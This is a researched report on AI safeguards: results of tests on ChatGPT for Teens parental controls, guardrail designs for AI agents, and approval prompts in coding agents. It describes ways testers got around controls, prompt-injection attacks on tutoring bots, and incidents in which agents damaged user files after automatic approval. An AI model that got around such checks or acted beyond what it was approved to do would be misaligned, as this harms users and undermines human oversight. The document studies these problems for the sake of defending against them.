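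To test the alerts, the researchers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. Posing as teenagers in crisis, they explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Longer tests on two other accounts, which lasted weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

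Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a long history of troubling conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. OpenAI disputes this. Alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and the company told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer but didn't report how many.

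Both explanations are uncertain. The delay can't easily explain the lack of alerts from accounts that had been linked for more than three hours. The accounts that did produce alerts differed from the new ones in their past conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks and were on paid plans. A better test would link all the accounts a day in advance and vary only the past conversations.

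Even if the delay explains all the missing alerts, it is a serious usability problem. A worried parent might link the accounts on the evening of a crisis and assume that the alerts are already working. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page after reviewing Common Sense Media's draft. It would be more useful to tell parents, as soon as they finish linking the accounts, when alerts will begin. The alerts that did arrive also failed to give the time of the conversation.

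Testers could easily avoid study hours by leaving study mode from within the chat, without changing any settings, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Some replies in study mode also offered a "Show me the answer" button. With study mode off, ChatGPT displayed a reminder suggesting it in 91% of runs but still completed the homework in all 80 runs. OpenAI describes the button as giving teenagers a choice in how they learn. That may be reasonable for a study aid, but a parent who schedules study hours probably expects them to be enforced.

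Quiet hours were stricter, and testers could get around them only by changing a setting on the device. Common Sense Media recommends enforcing both schedules according to the hours the parent chose, regardless of the device's clock.

The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that did the testing, and KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media receives money from several technology companies whose services it evaluates. This funding makes it less likely that hostility to OpenAI explains the harsh rating.

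### How many families use parental controls

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of families with linked accounts. Torney and Radesky asked for that figure at the launch in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They argued that similar controls on social media had done little for most families because many people found them confusing or never turned them on.

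The closest available evidence on how many families use parental controls concerns phones. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026) draws on a survey of about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had parental controls on the device and 68% had at least one household rule about using it. Fewer families probably use parental controls for any single chatbot, because the parent needs an account with the same company and the teenager has to agree.

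Many parents also don't know that their child uses chatbots, so they don't know there is anything to control. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) found that 51% of US parents of teenagers thought their child used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents weren't sure. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion.

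Most users of phone controls are satisfied with them. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, between 81% and 86% of parents and children said that the controls on their devices worked. But families may not notice when a control fails, because a parent who receives no alerts can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the alerts stopped working.

### How much a parent should see

Most parents and teenagers favor alerts about worrying chatbot conversations. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a poll of 1,511 US parents, 85% of whom wanted chatbots to alert them if a child discussed anything harmful or illegal. *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (Family Online Safety Institute, 2026) covers 1,003 teenagers who use chatbots and 1,002 parents of such teenagers. Warnings about concerning questions appealed to 89% of the parents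 and 81% of the teenagers. Time limits were the least popular tool, though 66% of teenagers thought they would help.

In the same survey, 84% of teenagers said they would be okay with a parent checking their chatbot history. OpenAI's ban on showing transcripts therefore gives teenagers more privacy than most of them ask for. But a teenager who agrees in general, and doesn't mind a parent seeing homework questions, might still need privacy to write about sexuality or violence at home.

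In one Common Sense Media test, the tester posed as a 14-year-old with an abusive father and wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father could have made the girl's situation worse. A human reviewer might recognise such a case, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain what reviewers do when the parent may be the threat.

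Teenagers who expect a parent to read everything may also write less honestly or move to an unlinked account, which sends no alerts. The adults in Kwesi and colleagues' study had similar worries about spouses and relatives, but nobody has shown that teenagers would react the same way.

Common Sense Media wants alerts to parents to include the time and more details of the conversation. The time and urgency would help a parent respond while revealing very little, but quotations would reveal much more. Vaishnavi J (2025) argues in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* that companies often treat safety and privacy as opposites when some designs improve both.

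Teenagers should also know whether a chatbot might alert their parents before they confide in it. In one test on a linked account, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager told this could reasonably feel betrayed if an alert followed.

### Protection by estimated age

Age-based defaults work without any action by a parent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter teen mode automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can be based on the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. If a teenager has no linked parent, the content safeguards still apply, but no alerts are sent to a parent.

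If the system wrongly estimates that an adult is a teenager, the adult has to verify their age through an outside identity service to leave teen mode, while a teenager mistaken for an adult gets no teen protections. With a stricter cut-off, the system would identify more teenagers, but more adults would have to verify their age. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney complained that OpenAI had not published the rate of either error.

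Common Sense Media tried to trigger ChatGPT's age estimate on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this in its replies, but no account switched to teen mode. A week of artificial use can't establish an error rate, and the estimate may take longer than that to update. Still, a user who states their age is an easy case, and a parent who saw those replies might wrongly assume that teen protections were on.

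US policymakers disagree about whether to rely on parents or companies to protect minors. According to Kwesi and colleagues, the Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 relies on account controls that parents manage, while California favours checking the companies' own safeguards. A bill before Congress, the KIDS Act, would require platforms to provide parental tools. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, opposes it, and critics point out that companies would have no legal duty to find out which users are minors.

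Kwesi and colleagues favour California's approach because their participants often misunderstood the controls. Their study is only indirect evidence, since the participants were adults choosing settings for themselves. The figures on parents are stronger evidence. If half of families with smartphones don't use the controls already on those phones, and many parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot, protections that a parent has to turn on will miss a large share of children.

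Parents are still better placed to make choices that differ between families. No company can know when a particular teenager should be asleep, so it makes sense for families to set quiet hours. Training on teenagers' conversations is different because most parents seem to want it off. In polling for the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), 86% of parents wanted technology companies banned from harvesting children's data. "Harvesting" is a loaded word, and a neutral question might have drawn less support, but the majority is large enough to suggest that OpenAI should turn training off by default for teenagers, rather than on. Families who wanted to contribute could still turn it on, and parents who never opened the menu would already have it off.

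## Guardrails that builders and administrators configure

A company that builds a product on someone else's model inherits the model's refusals and adds its own guardrails. Its settings apply to every user, so one bad setting can wrongly block requests from thousands of people who never see it. Administrators at schools and employers choose similar settings for smaller groups.

### What a builder can set

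The table gives four kinds of setting, with examples of how an airline might use them in a customer-service agent.

| Setting | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | "Don't offer compensation unless the customer asks for it" | The model's interpretation |
| Filter categories and thresholds | Block any message that scores above 0.5 for violence | A model gives the score, and software applies the threshold |
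| Lists of permitted and forbidden requests | Permit questions about bookings, forbid medical advice | A model judges whether a request fits the list, and software blocks it |
| Coded rules on tool use | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer | Software |

Written instructions usually go in the system prompt, text that the model receives before anything the user types. A builder can change them by editing a sentence, but the model may misinterpret them. They also rank below the model developer's instructions, as *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out, so a builder's rule may have no effect if it conflicts with one of the developer's.

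Kumar, Birur and colleagues explain in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) that the filters model providers sell use a threshold, the cut-off score described earlier. Some filters report only a yes or no, so the builder has no threshold to adjust. The builder can then use a general-purpose model as a judge, with written instructions on what to block, and change the wording to make it stricter or looser.

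A coded rule runs as ordinary program code whenever the agent tries to use a tool. For example, to check who owns a ticket, the program compares two account numbers, and nothing the customer writes can change how that comparison works.

### Choosing how strict a filter should be

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared guardrails for a chatbot that teaches programming. The tutor should give hints rather than finished code, so most "attacks" were attempts by students to get a full solution. The test used 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, such as why a variable was undefined. It covered NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that uses a large model to screen messages; Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta; and Maiorano's own filters.

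| Guardrail and setting | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.44% | 0% |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.22% |
| NeMo Guardrails, strict | 0% | 16.22% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.01 | 36.0% | 3.60% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% |
| Maiorano's filters | 46.34% | 0% |

Switching NeMo from "balanced" to "permissive" let through 9 attacks and avoided 18 false blocks. That seems a good trade for a tutor, because a missed attack may give one student a homework answer, while a false block leaves an honest student stuck. The "balanced" setting gave the same results as "strict" and blocked about one harmless question in six, although its name suggests a middle option.

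Maiorano judges NeMo unsuitable for interactive tutoring, partly because of its false blocks, but NeMo's permissive setting produced no false blocks. Delay and cost are better objections. On the balanced setting, NeMo took about 1.5 seconds per message, and the permissive setting was about 0.2 seconds slower, while Maiorano's filters took 2.5 milliseconds. NeMo also cost $12.50 per thousand messages on the balanced setting.

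Average false-block rates can also obscure differences between groups of users. Simulated beginners and career changers asked 41 of the 111 harmless questions but received 11 of NeMo's 18 false blocks on the balanced setting. These numbers are small, and all the questions were synthetic. Results showing no false blocks are also uncertain, because a guardrail that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions could still block none in a sample of 111.

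Maiorano's filters rely partly on 30 text patterns, such as "give" followed by "full" and "solution". They missed 25.1% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Portuguese ones, partly because many Portuguese phrasings matched none of the patterns, which people have to write in advance.

A miss by one guardrail doesn't always cause harm, because another may catch it. Of the 171 attacks that passed Maiorano's filters, the model provider's own filter stopped 71. The tutor, following its written instructions, refused or redirected the other 100. The automated check behind that result could have overlooked small leaks, but the result suggests that a builder can use a more permissive filter when good guardrails are behind it.

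Builders can also start from the error rate they are willing to accept. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the builder sets a maximum miss rate. Software then tries many versions of the judge's instructions and keeps the one that passes the most harmless requests within that limit. In one test, where the attacks were instructions hidden inside ordinary documents, the chosen version passed 78% of harmless cases with a 10% limit on misses, 85% with a 20% limit and 89% with a 30% limit.

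The unoptimised instructions passed 93% of harmless cases but missed 38% of attacks. A builder who tried them only on ordinary requests would have thought they worked well. The method needs labelled examples of both attacks and harmless requests, and its statistical guarantee holds only if future requests resemble those examples. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. In a separate test by Jawad and colleagues, instructions from one standard optimiser, which had missed 37% of single attacks, missed about 80% when the attacker had 40 attempts.

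### Lists of permitted and forbidden requests

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. A small, fast model compares each user message and each agent reply with lists of what that agent may and may not handle. The researchers tested it on 2,000 messages for four kinds of agent, including a banking agent and a travel agent. About half of the 996 prohibited messages were attacks. The rest were outside the agent's job, such as a request for the banking agent to book a hotel.

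| What the model received | Prohibited turns blocked (of 996) | Miss rate | Permitted turns blocked (of 1,004) | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent (baseline) | 747 | 25.0% | 37 | 3.7% |
| A forbidden list | 508 | 49.0% | 87 | 8.7% |
| A permitted list, after one revision | 949 | 4.7% | 36 | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 976 | 2.0% | 82 | 8.2% |

The baseline missed 249 of the 996 prohibited turns (25.0%) and blocked 37 of the 1,004 permitted ones (3.7%). With both lists, the model missed 20 prohibited turns (2.0%) but blocked 82 permitted ones (8.2%).

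The revised permitted list alone caught 202 more prohibited turns than the baseline, with one fewer false block. Adding a forbidden list caught another 27 prohibited turns but blocked 46 more permitted ones. Together the two lists caught 229 more prohibited turns than the baseline with 45 more false blocks, but most of that gain came from the permitted list, so the combined result doesn't show whether the forbidden list is worth adding.

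Whether adding the forbidden list is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common prohibited requests are. Prohibited requests made up half of the test, but a real agent probably receives far fewer. Suppose they are 1% of 10,000 requests. At the rates in the table, adding the list would stop about 3 more prohibited requests and about 450 more harmless ones, or roughly 170 false blocks for each extra catch. Few builders would accept that for an agent that answers travel questions, but it might be worthwhile for one that can move money, if a single miss could empty an account.

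The forbidden list alone caught only 14.5% of the requests outside the agent's job. Nobody can list everything a banking agent shouldn't do, while a list of what it should do is fairly short. Pal and colleagues warn that overlapping entries give the model conflicting evidence, which may be why using both lists produced more false blocks.

Builders also have to decide what counts as an error. Another 180 turns combined a permitted request with a prohibited one, and the system blocked 92.2% of them. If the builder thinks the agent should have handled the permitted half, the false-block rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

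The test probably overstates how well the permitted list works. The researchers labelled the turns using the guardrail's own list, so the results measure how well the model applies that list. They can't show whether the list covers what customers need, because a legitimate request that the builder forgot to include would count as prohibited.

### Rules written as code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many of an agent's rules could be written as code, which they call symbolic guardrails. They examined 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that 93 (74%) could be coded and that 88 of those needed only simple checks.

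The most common check compares the details of a tool call with the company's records, for example to stop an agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed. Other simple checks reject output in the wrong format, require the user's confirmation before an action, or replace the model's wording with a fixed message. Only five rules needed more complex checks, such as blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in, or tracking where private information goes.

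Rules about tone, inventing facts and common sense were hard to code, as were some rules about the order of a conversation. A builder can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that software can check. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the airline's compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". But a customer who asked for "my money back" would then be wrongly blocked, so the cruder rule may be harder to use.

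The researchers then ran the agents with and without coded rules, keeping the full written policy in the system prompt both times. Without coded rules, the agents broke at least one codable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The 78% figure came from an agent with very general tools, on tasks designed to provoke violations. With coded rules there were no such violations, but this follows from the design, because the software rejected every tool call that broke a coded rule.

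The effect on task success is more informative, since strict rules could have stopped agents from finishing their work.

| Agent and model | Success without coded rules | Success with coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline differences could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped. When the software rejected an action, the message identified the rule it had broken, so the agent could try a permitted alternative.

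These were simulations in which a model played the customer, and a model also wrote the medical rules. A mistake in a coded rule would wrongly block or allow the same cases every time.

Models can follow a short, clear rule without code to enforce it. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models from five families, given a written policy and a task, acted without required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. The airline agent, by contrast, had dozens of rules to follow at once. A second model that checks the first can also miss violations. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a model that checked agents against written policies made 1,091 errors, and 90.3% of them were violations it failed to flag. It made errors more often on tasks with more than nine steps, and it sometimes confused clicking on a text box with typing in it. It therefore makes sense to use code to enforce the rules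 whose violation would be expensive and leave matters such as tone to written instructions.

### Writing and testing a policy

Someone has to write a policy before a model or program can apply it, and even specialists often leave it vague. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security. The agent received no safety rules in 49 tests and only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", in another 19.

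*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways for people who aren't programmers to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments: writing instructions for a language model, writing keyword rules and labelling examples. Each of the 37 participants tried all three methods and had 15 minutes for each. The researchers then compared the filters' decisions with the participant's own judgments of 100 comments.

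Written instructions caught the most unwanted comments, about 23 percentage points more than keyword rules. But the filters reached 95% of their best overall score within five minutes, and they did not get better at leaving harmless comments alone. Making existing categories of unwanted comments more precise took more thought, and participants tended to add new categories instead. A policy written this way will catch more unwanted comments as it grows, but it will still block harmless ones. Some participants tried to fix mistakes by pasting misjudged comments into their instructions as examples.

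Labelling examples was easiest for people who could recognise a bad comment but couldn't describe the type. Keyword rules suited people who wanted to block a specific topic. A good tool might therefore let people start by labelling examples, then suggest a written rule that fits those labels.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested a tool of roughly this kind. The tool generated borderline comments, and the user marked the model's mistakes and gave a reason for each. The tool then generated similar comments to check the reason, suggested a revised instruction and showed the old and new decisions side by side. Sixteen students used both this tool and a basic editor, for up to ten minutes each. Filters made with the basic editor scored 0.56 for agreement with the students' judgments, and those made with the tool scored 0.69, where 1 means no misses and no false blocks.

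The basic editor let students test comments they made up, but these exposed fewer of the model's mistakes. Four of the 16 students finished with instructions that changed none of the model's decisions on 20 real comments, and they had little chance of noticing this without a larger set of test cases. The experiment can't show which feature helped most, because the students received all of them together.

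Professionals often test informally too. One developer interviewed for the same study said that three colleagues tried about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two, then settled on the system prompt because the results looked good. Another said that proper human review was possible only about once a month.

Policies with several authors can also contradict themselves. Participants in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) found it easy to contribute to shared policy files but spent time looking for conflicts and overlaps, so the researchers built software to help find these. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor in which several people draft a policy together while each tries out its effect on the model. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) presents a tool that turns plain-language access rules into code and shows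 each stage, so that the person writing the rule can correct translation errors before it takes effect.

Evidence on how well people write policies is still limited. The two experiments had 53 participants in total, the students had all studied AI, and both tasks involved moderating comments for a few minutes. Neither experiment tested the harder job an administrator has when setting rules for an agent with access to company files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people writing rules for their own agents chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later.

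Test cases still seem worth the effort, because a builder can rerun them whenever the policy changes. They should include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, since those are most likely to reveal false blocks. Uber also runs each new policy in "shadow mode", where the guardrail records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Staff review cases where the old and new policies give different results, then enforce the new one for a small share of traffic and keep the old one ready to restore. Shadow mode can reveal legitimate requests that nobody thought to put on the permitted list, before the policy turns any customer away.

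## Approval prompts and the limits of attention

Builders and administrators can't set rules in advance for everything an agent might do. When no rule allows or forbids an action, many agents stop and ask the user. Much of the evidence about these approval prompts comes from coding agents, especially Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer.

### From proposed action to execution

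Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model reads some files, concludes that old build files are causing the problem, and proposes a command to delete the "build" folder. The folder is still there, because the model can only request a tool, and a separate program on the developer's computer carries out the request.

That program first checks the request against any standing rules, which may allow or forbid it immediately. If no rule applies, the program pauses the agent and displays a prompt. Claude Code's Manual mode does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the developer allows the command, the program runs it and passes the result back to the model, which chooses its next step. If the developer denies it, the model receives the denial and usually tries something else.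 The prompt may also offer "always allow", which creates a standing rule for similar requests.

Manual mode was the default in Claude Code until August 2026. An automated reviewer now makes the approval decisions in most new sessions, unless the user switches back to manual mode.

An agent that asks for approval can't continue until someone answers, so a developer who leaves for lunch may come back to find that it stopped after a minute. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 50 conventional prompts would take almost 14 minutes, and 50 of the more informative ones about 28 minutes. Participants also rated their workload higher with the informative design, at 43.0 on a standard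 scale compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

### Design choices in 21 products

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 research papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent was working, but only five of the papers proposed a way to do so. The table shows designers' main choices. Most of the products in it are coding agents, but Manus and ChatGPT are general assistants and LangChain is a toolkit for building agents.

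| Design choice | Options and examples |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | One command (Claude Code); a plan, and later the finished code (Devin); access to something new (Gemini CLI) |
| When the agent asks | Before every action (Gemini CLI's restricted mode); when an action would leave the sandbox (Codex); when an action seems risky (Cursor) |
| What the prompt shows | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions); the text of the command (Claude Code); a summary with details on request (GitHub Copilot) |
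| What the user can answer | Allow or deny (ChatGPT Actions); edit the action first (LangChain); add comments (Devin) |
| How long approval lasts | For one action; for the session (Copilot CLI); permanently ("always allow" in Manus) |
| How the product reduces prompts | Remembering approvals (Manus); running sandboxed actions without asking (Codex); asking about plans (Devin); turning prompts off (Cursor's Auto-Run) |

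Most products ask the user to approve one command at a time. This gives the user precise control but causes the most interruptions. These prompts also tend to show the least information. Wang and colleagues found the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file, on less common kinds of approval.

Remembering approvals is the most common way to reduce prompts. It works immediately, but each "always allow" permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one, but a plan can't list every command the agent will later choose. Devin adds a second check on the finished code, which can catch a bad edit but may come too late to prevent a deleted database or a leaked password.

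A sandbox removes approval prompts for actions that can't reach anything important. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This should also make the remaining prompts more useful to read. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the user sees 1 dangerous action in 160 prompts. The benefit depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, since a sandbox that can reach a live database may let the agent delete the database without asking.

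Another approach is to estimate the risk of each action and ask the user to approve only the riskiest ones. The research system RTBAS did this and stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests, with only a 2% loss in useful work. None of the surveyed products had adopted it.

The survey relies on public documentation, and part of what it reports is already out of date. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check an agent's actions against the user's request. Anthropic had described a reviewer of this kind in March 2026, and by August it was replacing approval prompts for most Claude Code users.

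Many users have also chosen to turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a few involved both problems. Incident reports leave out the occasions when a prompt prevented damage, so they can't show how well prompts work for people who keep them on.

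### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97%. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

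The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 3% of the proposed actions are bad, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, 300 of them for bad actions.

| Reviewer | Prompts approved | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9,700 (97%) | 300 | 0 |
| Catches half of the bad actions | 9,700 (97%) | 150 | 150 |
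| Denies 3% at random | 9,700 (97%) | 9 | 291 |

Two users can have the same approval rate even if one stops every bad action and the other stops almost none. The rate is informative only if we also know what share of actions were bad. For example, if 6% were bad, someone who denied only 3% of actions must have approved at least half of the bad ones. Anthropic hasn't published that share for Claude Code.

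Many denials are probably meant to correct an agent's work rather than to prevent harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

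The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means the share of denials fell by more than half. Growing fatigue could explain this, but so could better models that propose fewer bad actions. The mix of users may also have changed, because people could choose the automated reviewer from March, and those who switched no longer answered most prompts.

Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people don't simply agree to everything. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command because it's usually written in ordinary language and covers many choices at once. A developer might also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. To compare how carefully users review plans and commands, we would need to know how many of each deserved rejection.

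*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if human approval is only a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. Approval rates alone don't show whether reviewers approved bad proposals, but planted tests do because the researcher knows which proposals are faulty.

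### What developers admit and what their reviews show

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, but 64% often did so for at least one type.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). A developer can inspect every line of the finished program and still miss a command that copied a password elsewhere, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

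Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may itself lead to incidents that people then know about, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The data are also self-reported by volunteers, who may underestimate how often they approve without reading.

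Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

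Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust. They point out that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the same pattern would appear if agents had started writing better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not directly measure code quality. It also concerns finished code, which reviewers can discuss for days, whereas an approval prompt holds up an agent until someone answers.

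In controlled experiments, researchers can set the quality of the work in advance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused visible failures. When the code passed the available checks despite a hidden fault, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some had run general checks that couldn't have revealed it.

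In earlier interviews for the same study, one person described checking an AI's work at first, then letting it continue once it was doing well. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. A third started checking again because of a fabricated citation. This helps explain why users so easily approve prompts without thinking. A prompt for a dangerous command often looks just like the harmless ones before it, so users have no visual cue to pay it more attention.

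### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own code or real projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic then checked whether its automated reviewer would have blocked the same commands.

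The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
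| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The human check added very little here, although two checks often work better than one because each catches some of the other's mistakes. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

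Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate didn't change. The decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts might have differed from the rest, perhaps by answering faster.

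Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about what happened in a test environment. Breaks or limits on the number of prompts per session would probably not fix all of these problems.

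### How the design could bias the result

With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the design of the experiment could affect it far more.

| Feature | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code | Lowers the human score, because testers may not know which files or systems matter |
| Nothing real at stake | Lowers the human score, because a mistake costs the tester nothing |
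| Testers knew that someone was evaluating them | Raises the human score if it made them careful, but lowers it if they concentrated on the coding task instead |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Raises both scores compared with subtler cases |
| A command swapped into an ongoing task | Could raise both scores, because the command may not fit the user's request |
| One dangerous command per session | Lowers the human score compared with a test full of dangerous requests, but is closer to ordinary work |
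| Anthropic testing its own product | Could favour the automated reviewer through the choice of commands and setting |

The lack of real stakes is probably the biggest problem. Many participants in Sotirakopoulos and colleagues' browser-warning experiment said they clicked through the warnings because they were in a laboratory. A developer working on a company's live database has much more reason to read a deletion command.

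Expectations also affect what people notice. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, although many of the violations were hard to see. Their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two groups saw different requests, so we can't attribute the entire gap to attention, but a test with many unsafe requests probably overestimates how alert people are in everyday work.

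Testing with clearly dangerous commands may help the automated reviewer more than people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites the AmPermBench test, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A user reviewing the agent's actions would know what they had meant by their request.

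Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands people and the reviewer wrongly blocked, only how many dangerous ones each stopped. A reviewer that blocked every command would have stopped all the dangerous ones but been useless. Overblocking is unlikely to explain the reviewer's result, since in an earlier test the March version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Still, the comparison would have been much more useful if it had included false blocks by people and by the reviewer in the same sessions.

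Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it announced that the reviewer would become the default. It didn't publish the full list of commands, so outsiders can't check whether the commands closely matched the kinds of action the reviewer is instructed to block. An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which protects against miscounting but not against the choice of a test that favours the reviewer.

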